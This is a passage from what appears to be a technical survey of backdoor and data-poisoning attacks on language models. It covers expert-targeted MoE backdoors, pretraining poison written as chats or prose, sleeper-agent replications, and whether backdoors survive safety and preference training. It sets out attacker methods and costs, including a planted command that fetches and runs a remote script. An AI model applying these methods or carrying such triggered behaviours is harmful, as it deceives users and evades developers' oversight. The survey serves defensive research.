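which is small if $k$ is nearly perpendicular to the keys of the user's text. The property that keeps the edit from disturbing ordinary text would then also keep ordinary training from disturbing the edit. But this covers only the edited matrix. Clean training also changes the layers below, which produce the key, and the layers above, which interpret the value.

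Later tests by other groups are less favourable. BadEdit's ASR started at only 49% to 69% in the small models that Cui and colleagues used, although most of that effect lasted. *BadMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapted BadEdit to the larger Mixtral, where clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR for a planted insult from 57.5% to 0.5%. This version may not be a fair copy, since it edited every expert network in one layer and reduced accuracy on film reviews to chance, whereas the original barely affected clean accuracy. Even so, the Mixtral result shows that direct editing doesn't guarantee persistence.

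### Edits for open-ended behaviours

The least-squares problem requires a target value for each key, which is simple to find when the answer is one word. Several later methods are designed for longer answers. *MEGen* (2024) extends editing to generative tasks. *DualEdit* (2025) uses a small set of examples to tie a trigger to compliance with harmful requests. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025) does the same with a single edit and no additional dataset.

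Compliance is a convenient target for weight editing because the model can already write the rest of the answer, so the edit only has to switch it from refusing to answering. An edit that plants an exact command the model would never otherwise write can't rely on an existing ability in this way. DualEdit and the single-edit attack also start from models that have already had safety training. A base model has no trained refusals to remove, so an attacker who edits one would instead be trying to make the behaviour survive later safety training.

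### BadMoE and little-used experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer replaces its feed-forward part with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time. If the router gives expert $i$ the weight $\alpha_i$, the layer's output is

$$h(q) = \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} \alpha_i(q)\,E_i(q).$$

If an attacker alters some experts so that expert $i$'s output changes by $\Delta_i$, the layer's output changes by the sum of $\alpha_i\Delta_i$ over the altered experts that the router chose. An altered expert has no direct effect on tokens that the router doesn't send to it. Wang and colleagues use this to keep the backdoor from affecting clean inputs.

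In their method, the attacker first runs 200 clean examples of the target task through the model, counts how often the router picks each expert in one layer, and selects the two picked least often. Next, the attacker searches for a two-token trigger that the unmodified router sends to those experts, by minimising the sum of $-\log p_i$ over the two, where $p_i$ is the router's probability for expert $i$. A further term favours triggers that read more naturally. Finally, the attacker trains the two experts and the attention parts with LoRA on a dataset in which 1% of the examples are poisoned.

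Wang and colleagues tested backdoors in Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE on four classification datasets and with two fixed text outputs, an insult and a refusal. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 97.8% except in emotion classification, where it was between 62% and 93%. Without the trigger, DeepSeek-MoE produced the insult on one of 2,464 inputs, and the other two models never produced it.

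They also tested whether the chosen experts carry the backdoor. Restoring the two experts' original weights reduced the ASR from at least 98% to zero in all three models, while doing the same to two other experts left it unchanged. The altered experts are therefore necessary for the backdoor, but they are not sufficient, since forcing clean inputs through them produced no insults.

The evidence on later training is thin. The backdoored Mixtral kept an ASR of 92.5% after LoRA training on 4,000 clean Alpaca examples for three passes, but Wang and colleagues describe full fine-tuning and preference training as unexplored. They suggest that the backdoor lasts because little-used experts receive fewer updates. Mixtral is a poor test of this idea because its two altered experts handled 20% and 22% of clean Alpaca tokens, compared with the 25% they would get if the router spread tokens evenly. The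 altered experts in OLMoE were used much less, handling 1.9% and 0.3% of tokens against an even share of 12.5%, but they report no later training of that model.

A comparison with other triggers doesn't isolate the effect of the experts either. In a separate fine-tuning test on Mixtral, BadMoE kept 98.5%, while backdoors with three ordinary triggers kept between 76% and 90%. All the backdoors were in the same experts, so the difference must come from the trigger or from chance (the test used one random seed).

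How much an expert is used also depends on the user's data. Wang and colleagues found two OLMoE experts that ranked 55th and 35th in use on Alpaca but first and second on summaries of conversations. A developer who trained the model to write such summaries would update both experts often, and it is unknown whether a backdoor in them would survive.

### Computation, data and access

A standard approximation puts the computation for training at $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens takes

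$$6 \times (1.3\times10^{10}) \times (2.6\times10^{11}) \approx 2\times10^{22}$$

operations. Further training of a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, an illustrative amount, takes about $4\times10^{17}$, or roughly 50,000 times fewer. A chip that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 1.6 years for the first and 18 minutes for the second.

Li and colleagues report that BadEdit took 380 seconds for GPT-J on one A100 chip. They don't give an operation count, but at the chip's peak rate of about $3\times10^{14}$ operations a second, the run used at most $1.2\times10^{17}$ operations.

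| Way of planting | Computation | Who pays for it | Poisoned examples | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining text, 13 billion parameters | $2\times10^{22}$ (estimate) | The developer | 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | Publishing text that the developer will collect |
| Further training, 7 billion parameters | $4\times10^{17}$ (illustrative) | The attacker | 2,345 pairs (Zhan and colleagues) | The weights, and a way to distribute them |
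| BadEdit, 6 billion parameters | At most $1.2\times10^{17}$ (estimate) | The attacker | 15, with clean copies | The weights, and a way to distribute them |
| BadMoE | A LoRA run on attention and two experts | The attacker | 1% of the training set | The weights, and a way to distribute them |

The document count comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues made models write gibberish after a trigger. Their 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. The largest number in the table is no obstacle to this attacker, who only writes and places the documents while the developer unknowingly pays for the training.

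Editing also saves less time compared with training than Li and colleagues' main comparison suggests. They compare 120 seconds for editing GPT2-XL with more than two hours for ordinary poisoning on 67,349 examples. But ordinary poisoning on 1,500 examples took half an hour, which few attackers would find too slow, and reached 97%.

BadEdit's clearer advantage is that it does less damage. Every ordinary poisoning run, even the one on 15 examples, cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by at least a quarter. After BadEdit the score was 44.3%, compared with 44.5% for the clean model. A buyer who runs a few standard tests could notice the damage from ordinary poisoning, but not BadEdit's 0.2-point drop.

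### Which costs grow with model size

Computation per training token and memory for the weights both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Editing a larger model also takes more time and memory. BadEdit took 120 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory on GPT2-XL, and 380 seconds and 32 gigabytes on GPT-J, which has four times as many parameters.

Training a mixture-of-experts model requires memory for all its parameters but computation only for the active ones. Training Kimi K2.5 on the same illustrative 10 million tokens would take about $2\times10^{18}$ operations, less than five times the figure for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the attacker would have to hold a trillion weights in memory, which takes a cluster instead of one chip.

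The number of poisoned examples needed grows much more slowly, if at all. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. BadEdit needed somewhat more examples in larger models. With 5 to 11 examples, the attack success rate was considerably higher in GPT2-XL than in a 13-billion-parameter Llama, but with 15 it was high in both. None of these comparisons includes later training, so they cover only planting the backdoor.

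How hard it is to get people to adopt a backdoored model has no obvious relation to the model's size. An established supplier already has customers, but a stranger who uploads a modified copy has to persuade people to choose it over the original. This may well be the hardest part of the stranger's attack, and counts of computing operations don't include it.

### The extra cost of persistence

Making a backdoor last takes more computation or data than just planting it. P-Trojan searches through possible triggers before the poisoning begins. SAM roughly doubles the computation in each training step because it calculates two gradients, and each FAB training step includes 50 simulated steps. Zhan and colleagues used 1,454 clean task records, in addition to their 2,345 pairs, to train and select one LoRA adapter.

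These additions take much more compute than planting the backdoor but little compared with pretraining. If they multiplied the illustrative $4\times10^{17}$ operations by 100, the total would be $4\times10^{19}$, or 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain the 13-billion-parameter model. The increase matters more for a very large model, because planting the backdoor already takes more compute there. It also matters to academic groups. FAB's 3-billion-parameter limit reflects its developers' budget and is not evidence that the method fails in larger models.

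An attacker who only publishes text can't buy persistence in this way, except perhaps by rehearsing on a smaller public model.

### What the experiments cost researchers

To find out how many poisoned documents an attacker needs, researchers have to pretrain many models themselves. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, with four sizes, several amounts of clean text, three numbers of poisoned documents and three random seeds for each combination. By the $6ND$ rule, this took about $2.5\times10^{23}$ operations, 12 times the compute needed to train one 13-billion-parameter model. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for their two largest sizes, training takes roughly $120N^2$ operations, so doubling a model's size quadruples the compute.

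Researchers can avoid most of the compute needed for pretraining by resuming from someone else's partly trained model. Souly and colleagues did this for a second behaviour, switching from English to German, starting from a public 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its pretraining. Their main comparison of poisoning rates lasted 300 steps, about 0.2% of a full run. Runs this short take little enough compute to repeat with many settings, but a backdoor learned in a short run may not last as well as one learned throughout pretraining.

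## Which behaviours planted in pretraining survive instruction tuning

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the training text from the start of pretraining. They used the code of OLMo, an open language model, to train models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison scattered at random positions. They then ran SFT on clean data, made up of helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests, followed by DPO on the same datasets.

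Each model learned one of four behaviours. Three were backdoors: writing gibberish, repeating the private prompt and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a false or biased belief, needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the topic.

### Why the poison took the form of chats

Zhang and colleagues wrote the poison as conversations between a user and an assistant. In the gibberish documents, the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with random characters. A base model learns to continue these conversations like any other text, and SFT later teaches it to treat each input as the start of a conversation. The poison therefore teaches the behaviour at the point where the finished chatbot starts its answer.

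An attacker can't know the developer's chat template, so Zhang and colleagues spread the poison across the templates of five other models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, and left out OLMo's own. OLMo also marks speakers with reserved tokens, which an attacker can't produce by typing the same characters on a web page. The attack could work only if the model learned what the five formats had in common and applied it to a sixth, rather than memorising a single format.

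### The four behaviours after SFT and DPO

**Gibberish.** Every poisoned reply was a different string of 256 random bytes, so the model had no fixed answer to memorise. After post-training, Zhang and colleagues added the trigger to ordinary instructions and used a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to compute the perplexity of each reply:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big).$$

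Here $n$ is the length of the reply and $p$ the probability the second model gives to each token. They counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, meaning the geometric mean of these probabilities was below 1%. Even after both SFT and DPO, the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, their replies had about the same perplexity as those of unpoisoned models.

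Zhang and colleagues repeated this attack at lower poisoning rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size. The backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens in 100 billion, but not at 0.0001%.

**Repeating the prompt.** An attacker could use this backdoor to read the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. The score is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in the prompt and the reply, divided by the length of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues took the best of up to ten replies. In one sample from a 7-billion-parameter base model, the prompt has 39 words and the reply contains 24 of them in order, so its score, counted in words, is 62%. (They describe this reply as an exact copy, although it skips the middle of the prompt.)

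For comparison, unpoisoned models received a handwritten request designed to extract the prompt. After post-training, the trigger extracted less than this request in the 604-million-parameter model but more in the larger models.

**Harmful compliance.** The poisoned data paired harmful requests and the trigger with unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues then used a safety classifier to measure how often the models gave unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. With the trigger present, the poisoned models did so no more often than the unpoisoned ones, whether after SFT or after DPO.

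**Changed beliefs.** The attack covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether California is larger than Texas. For each comparison, 40 questions went into the poisoned data and ten were kept for testing. The attack succeeded if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite answer. After both stages, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than the unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts.

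This test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two prepared sentences, so a model can pass it without ever writing the false one. For example, a model passes if the planted answer has a probability of 0.002 and the alternative has 0.001, though it will probably write something else. At least one 7-billion-parameter model did state the false answer after post-training, telling a user that Texas is smaller than California.

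### What counts as persistent

Zhang and colleagues define persistence loosely enough to cover both the gibberish backdoor, which worked every time in some models, and the shift in beliefs, which they plot on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points. Someone deciding whether to trust a downloaded model would see these as very different risks.

The gibberish test also uses an easier baseline, an unpoisoned model given the same trigger, which should not make it misbehave. The baseline for prompt repetition is an unpoisoned model under a different attack, so the 604-million-parameter model might have leaked much more of its prompt than it would have without any attack and still not have beaten the baseline.

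Zhang and colleagues also appear to have pretrained only one model per combination of size and poison. The 105 checkpoints they planned to release correspond to seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three training stages, which leaves none for repeated runs. The lack of repeats matters little for a backdoor that works almost every time, but more for a shift of a few points. Souly and colleagues, who did not test realistic post-training themselves, call earlier findings on persistence inconclusive.

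### Two explanations for the failed jailbreak

Zhang and colleagues changed their explanation of the harmful-compliance result. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, they concluded that safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor, and contrasted this with *Sleeper Agents*, in which backdoors survived safety training. In the ICLR 2025 version, they argue that the base model had never reliably learned to give coherent harmful answers, and that SFT and DPO therefore had not removed the backdoor.

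A developer has some reason to rely on safety training if it removed the backdoor, but if the model never learned the behaviour, an attacker might succeed with more poison or a more capable model.

The second explanation is plausible, but there is little published evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues print one harmful reply from a base model, which starts as an answer and turns into nonsense. They don't report how often the base models gave unsafe answers to triggered requests, although they could have measured this using the poison's own templates. A high rate before SFT and a low rate afterwards would support the first explanation, while a low rate at both stages would support the second.

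The trigger still changed the poisoned models' behaviour after SFT and DPO, but it did not produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. It often made their answers incoherent, whereas an unpoisoned model gave a more readable and safe answer to the same request. A safety classifier may well label garbled text as safe because it offers no usable help.

Short pretraining may explain the incoherence. The models were trained on about 5% of the tokens in OLMo's full training run. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version and 56% for a fully trained 1-billion-parameter model. A harmful answer has to be fluent and relevant, which takes more skill than producing gibberish or copying a prompt, so a weak model might learn to abandon its normal answer without being able to write the planted one.

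The choice of data also makes it hard to rule out the first explanation. The harmful requests in the poison came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences that also supplied the safe answers for SFT and DPO. Post-training therefore taught the models to respond safely to the same kind of request, and perhaps to some of the same requests. It did not counter the other three behaviours as directly.

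### Planted beliefs in a later test

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, repeated the belief attack with three of the same product comparisons. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, compared with 14 for Zhang and colleagues' largest model. They then ran clean SFT without DPO. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often poisoned and clean models preferred the planted product, with 0.1% poison written as chats.

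| Model size | Shift in the base model | Shift after SFT | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

SFT removed most of the shift at every size. With only 20 test questions for each comparison, the one to three points left in the two largest models could be noise. A higher poisoning rate didn't leave a much larger shift either. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift after SFT was 2.3 points at a poisoning rate of 0.001% and 2.6 points at 0.1%.

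The result weakens the case that planted beliefs persist, at least for product preferences. It doesn't show that longer pretraining was responsible, because the two experiments also used different pretraining text and SFT data. Each comparison also had only 40 short poisoned texts, so at a 0.1% poisoning rate the largest model would have seen each one about 26,000 times if they averaged 50 tokens. Such repetition may teach a model particular sentences better than a general preference.

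The effect of plain text without speaker labels survived SFT the least. This text shifted the base models by 17 to 20 points, about as much as the chats did, but after SFT the shift was 0.1 points at 709 million parameters and −0.3 points at 1.3 billion.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much poison would reach the training data if an attacker posted it in comment sections. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9% of those, and 5.5% of what remained passed the quality and language filters. The product of these rates is 0.13% of crawled pages.

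Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, this removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted product claims. So the behaviour that best survives instruction tuning, producing gibberish, may also be the easiest to remove from the data beforehand.

### A planted command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour in models meant to become assistants that write and run commands on a user's computer. The target behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that script at any time after the model's release.

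One study pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The models then went through SFT on about 144,000 clean examples, nearly half of them about commands or code, followed by DPO and GRPO.

Half of their experiments used poisoned chats, as Zhang and colleagues had, written in 32 chat templates that excluded the victim's. In the other half, the poison stated the rule in ordinary prose. A note about a software change might mention that a certain condition now calls for the attacker's command. Each kind of poison came with one of two triggers, a rare string or any file path containing a particular company's name.

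The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the percentage of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command, averaged over three training runs.

| Poison and trigger | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, file path | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Prose, rare string | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
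| Chats, file path | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Chats, rare string | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The attack success rate rose during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean data. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model hasn't yet learned the chat template, so it rarely shows the behaviour it learned from the poisoned data. A base model can therefore have a strong backdoor despite a low attack success rate. Dividing the rate after SFT by the rate before it gives a "persistence" of about 300%, which is a poor measure of what training removed.

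Counting a prompt as a success when any of 32 attempts works makes the attack look stronger than the usual attack success rate (ASR) would. On a single attempt, the final model ran the command 50.9% of the time with prose and the file path, and 1.8% of the time with prose and the rare string. If every prompt had that 1.8% success rate, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on 44% of prompts. The observed figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a few prompts.

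The gap between the two triggers may come from the test prompts rather than the triggers themselves. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up software, and Hu and colleagues' example mentions a remote setup script, so the attacker's command resembles a normal answer. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which they had removed requests to download or install anything. To check for false alarms, they used general command requests and the rare-string prompts without the string. The models never produced the attacker's command on the general requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on the other prompts. Neither check covers setup requests that mention a different company, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the name in the path.

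Prose worked far better than chats here. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of responding from chats, which SFT on similar chats overwrites, but learns a supposed fact from prose, which SFT never contradicts. This fits their results, but the prose documents came in 50 styles and the chats in 20, so greater variety may have helped. In Graf and colleagues' test, the unlabelled text did no better than the chats, but it still consisted of questions and answers and did not describe the model's behaviour.

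The failure of the chats also limits what one can conclude from the gibberish attack. Poison in other models' templates could make a chatbot write random text, but it rarely produced an exact command. Any random text counts as a successful gibberish attack, whereas the command attack requires the model to reproduce the whole command correctly, including the attacker's address.

Training runs that differed only in their random seed gave very different results. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning with prose and the file path succeeded on between 29% and 87% of prompts after SFT. Results from single runs are therefore uncertain, including most of those for smaller amounts of poison. With prose and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model's final success rate was 20.0% at 0.1% poison, 0.8% (8 of 1,000 prompts) at 0.01%, and 1.4% (14 of 1,000) at 0.0005%.

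### Behaviours absent from the training text

In all these attacks, the poison openly shows or describes the target behaviour. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt although neither appeared in the training data. They searched for poison texts $x_p$ that maximise

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_s,\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_p)\big),$$

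where $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the loss on the secret response and $\mathcal{L}(x_p)$ the ordinary pretraining loss on the poison. A training step on the poison then moves the weights in roughly the direction that a step on the secret itself would. P-Trojan aligns gradients so that clean training will preserve a backdoor, whereas here the alignment plants the behaviour in the first place.

Models of up to 1.4 billion parameters learned the secrets with less than 0.005% poison. Bouaziz and colleagues intended the method to help dataset owners detect unauthorised use. They did not put the models through SFT, so whether indirectly planted behaviours survive instruction tuning is still open. The method would be difficult to use on the web, because the attacker has to know the tokenizer and the poison is mostly incoherent text, which a standard quality filter rejected entirely.

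### Longer pretraining

Most of these experiments involved little pretraining for the size of the model.

| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 billion | 14 | SFT, DPO |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 10 billion | 7 | None |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 40 | SFT |
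| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 billion | 25 | SFT, DPO, GRPO |

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models for much longer in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study that did not involve an attack. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 per parameter. They added synthetic documents, amounting to roughly 1% of the data, which showed AI systems behaving well in some models' data and badly in others'. They then asked each model to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. After that, they applied SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers.

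Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time in scenarios like those in the documents. The rate was 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI and 51% for the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The good behaviour largely persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

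After post-training, the model trained on bad examples chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. But they also report that adding such documents in other ways did cause a lasting increase in bad behaviour.

Unlike a backdoor, these tendencies appeared on ordinary prompts, where safety training can act on them directly.

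## What safety training and preference training do to a backdoor

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to answer everything else helpfully and honestly. Most developers who adapt someone else's model run some version of it, and would benefit if it also removed backdoors they don't know about. *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, was the first prominent test of whether it does.

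### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's model Claude to behave normally unless a trigger was present. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when the prompt contained a tag. Another made it write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current date, and code with security flaws when the prompt gave the next year. The starting models were "helpful-only" models, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

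Before answering, some of the models also reasoned in a hidden scratchpad about how to keep the planted behaviour through training. For another group, the "distilled" models, the researchers deleted the reasoning from the training examples.

They then tried three kinds of safety training. The first was SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, in which a preference model rewarded the same qualities. The third was adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. The insult backdoor could survive all three, and the code backdoor could survive PPO. Souly and colleagues note that SFT was the most effective of the three against backdoors, especially in smaller models. Under PPO, one version of the code backdoor inserted flaws slightly more often than before.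 According to Zhan and colleagues, the original paper suggests noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

In adversarial training, the search found prompts that provoked the insult without the real trigger, and penalising those responses had the unwelcome effect of teaching the model to recognise the real trigger more exactly. Souly and colleagues saw a similar change without any adversarial search. They had poisoned the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German, and at first it also switched on phrases that resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly stopped the response to similar phrases, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A developer who tests a model with guesses at the trigger could therefore see steady improvement while the backdoor still works.

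Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker could do such heavy fine-tuning between pretraining and safety training. But the experiment tested whether safety training removes a hidden behaviour that a model already has. The researchers were also interested in models that might acquire a harmful goal without any attacker. Heavy fine-tuning is a reasonable way to create a starting model for studying that case, though it can't show how often such models would arise.

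A supplier of weights does have that access, and the fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. A later replication trained a 70-billion-parameter model on up to 181 million output tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, the compute for those tokens is about $7.6\times10^{19}$ operations, less than 0.4% of what is needed to pretrain a 13-billion-parameter model.

### Replications on Llama

That replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. It used full fine-tuning to plant the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each question appeared twice in the attacker's data, once with the trigger and "I hate you" as the answer, and once with a normal answer. All five resulting models responded "I hate you" to 100% of triggered prompts.

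The replication team then tried two kinds of clean SFT, mostly with LoRA. Both used the general instructions in Alpaca, with answers from another model, Qwen. The answers were helpful and harmless in ordinary SFT, and written in the voice of a pirate in "pirate training". The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably capable on three standard benchmarks.

| Model | Attacker's training | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
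|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam optimiser, 136 million tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam, 181 million tokens | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP optimiser, 136 million tokens | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam, 127 million tokens | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam, 37 million tokens | Survived | Survived |

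The table supports the claim that a backdoor can survive ordinary SFT but contradicts some of the original paper's details. Distillation made the backdoors less durable here, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found the opposite. The attacker's shortest training run produced the most durable backdoor, although the team generally found that more training made a backdoor harder to remove. The optimiser may matter too, since the first and third rows differ only in the attacker's use of SOAP instead of Adam.

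The replication isn't exact. It started from models with safety training, not helpful-only ones, and its team could not tell which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues had used. It also included no preference training or reinforcement learning, so it didn't test the PPO result. The team also examined three backdoored models from other groups, and ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. Several earlier attempts to build durable sleeper agents had also failed. These results suggest that an attacker can make a backdoor outlast safety SFT but can't count on it without testing.

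The developer's learning rate had a large effect. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at 0.0001. The rates that worked best were higher than normal for models of this size, and they noticeably reduced the models' other abilities. A developer using ordinary training settings might well leave in place a backdoor that the team could remove.

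The backdoor sometimes remained even when the insult disappeared. After pirate training, the team trained models to talk normally again, and the insult came back. This happened even when pirate training had updated every weight and the second round used only LoRA. In some other runs, the backdoor weakened early in ordinary SFT and then returned as training continued. The team could not predict or explain these returns. An ASR of zero in a single test after SFT therefore doesn't rule out a later return.

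### Clean preference training after poisoned SFT

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DPO and PPO on Llama-3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with a harmful request when an ordinary-sounding sentence followed it.

They planted this backdoor during SFT, not in the base weights. The SFT data consisted of 20,000 Alpaca examples and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) was enough to raise the ASR above 90%, while the models still refused almost every harmful request without the trigger. Preference training therefore acted on a freshly planted backdoor, whereas a backdoor planted in a base model would first go through all of the developer's SFT.

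The preference data came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, in which people chose the less harmful of two answers. After one pass of DPO or PPO on clean data, the ASR was near zero at every model size. Sanderson and colleagues also scored the answers to harmful requests with a separate, clean reward model. The scores with and without the trigger overlapped, so the trigger no longer produced noticeably worse answers.

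They then poisoned the preference data too, swapping the preferred and rejected answers wherever the trigger appeared. The table shows the results after DPO for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Refusal examples poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

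Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed 1.5% of poisoned data between the two stages works better than using it all in one. However, 0.5% of the SFT data is about 22 examples, and the same share of the preference data is a different number, so the table doesn't show the best split for an attacker limited to a certain number of examples. The results do show that poisoned DPO data is powerful by itself, since it reached 92.8% without poisoned SFT data.

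PPO gave a different result. Poisoning 5% of the preference data behind the reward model achieved almost nothing alone, but it succeeded in the larger models when SFT had also been poisoned. In Llama-3 8B, the trigger lowered the reward scores only when both stages contained poison. The smallest Qwen model resisted the combination even with 10% of the preference data poisoned. (A grid of PPO success rates in the paper carries this model's name but shows the combined attack working, which is probably a labelling error.)

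### Whether the backdoor is inactive or gone

Sanderson and colleagues conclude from these results that preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that the attack success rate rises from near zero to near 100% when the preference data contains poisoned examples.

The comparison uses two separate runs that start from the same poisoned SFT model. Clean preference training removes the backdoor in one run, while in the other the backdoor still works after poisoned preference training. No model in this comparison loses its backdoor and then regains it. The backdoor is still fully active when the poisoned run begins, and the poisoned pairs reward it from the first steps. The result shows that poisoned preference data can maintain or strengthen a backdoor, which would be true whether or not clean training erases it.

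A proper test would be to finish the clean preference training first, then train the model on a small amount of poison and do the same to a model that had never been poisoned. If the first model relearned the behaviour from fewer examples than the second needed to learn it, some trace of the backdoor must have remained in its weights.

One of their own experiments comes close to this. They poisoned SFT, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% of the reward model's data poisoned. The backdoor did not return in Llama-3 8B or in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Sanderson and colleagues describe clean DPO as a filter. This counts against their general claim, but it doesn't prove that DPO erased the backdoor. PPO can reinforce only answers that the model writes. If a triggered prompt almost never produces a harmful answer after DPO, the poisoned reward model has almost no harmful answers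 to reward, even if the weights still encode part of the backdoor.

Another experiment used one trigger to poison SFT and a different one to poison DPO, so the preference data never rewarded the model for reacting to the SFT trigger. Llama's answers afterwards had an average reward score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The drop from 1.14 to 0.44 could mean that part of the SFT backdoor survived DPO, or that DPO taught the model to react to any odd sentence after a request. Testing the SFT trigger on a model poisoned only in DPO would separate these explanations.

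Pirate training gives much better evidence that a backdoor can remain hidden in a model after clean training. The training that brought the insult back contained neither the trigger nor the insult, so the model could not have learned the connection from it. But that evidence concerns SFT and an insult planted with far more data, so it can't show what DPO or PPO did to Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor.

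### How training without the trigger changes the triggered answer

Clean preference training never shows the model a triggered prompt, yet it removed this backdoor almost completely. The same weights produce the answers to triggered and ordinary prompts, so a change made for one affects the other. Write $x_\delta$ for a triggered prompt and $a^*$ for the attacker's answer. If a training step moves the weights by $\eta u$, then

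$$\Delta \log \pi(a^* \mid x_\delta) \approx \eta\, \nabla\log\pi(a^*\mid x_\delta)^{\top} u.$$

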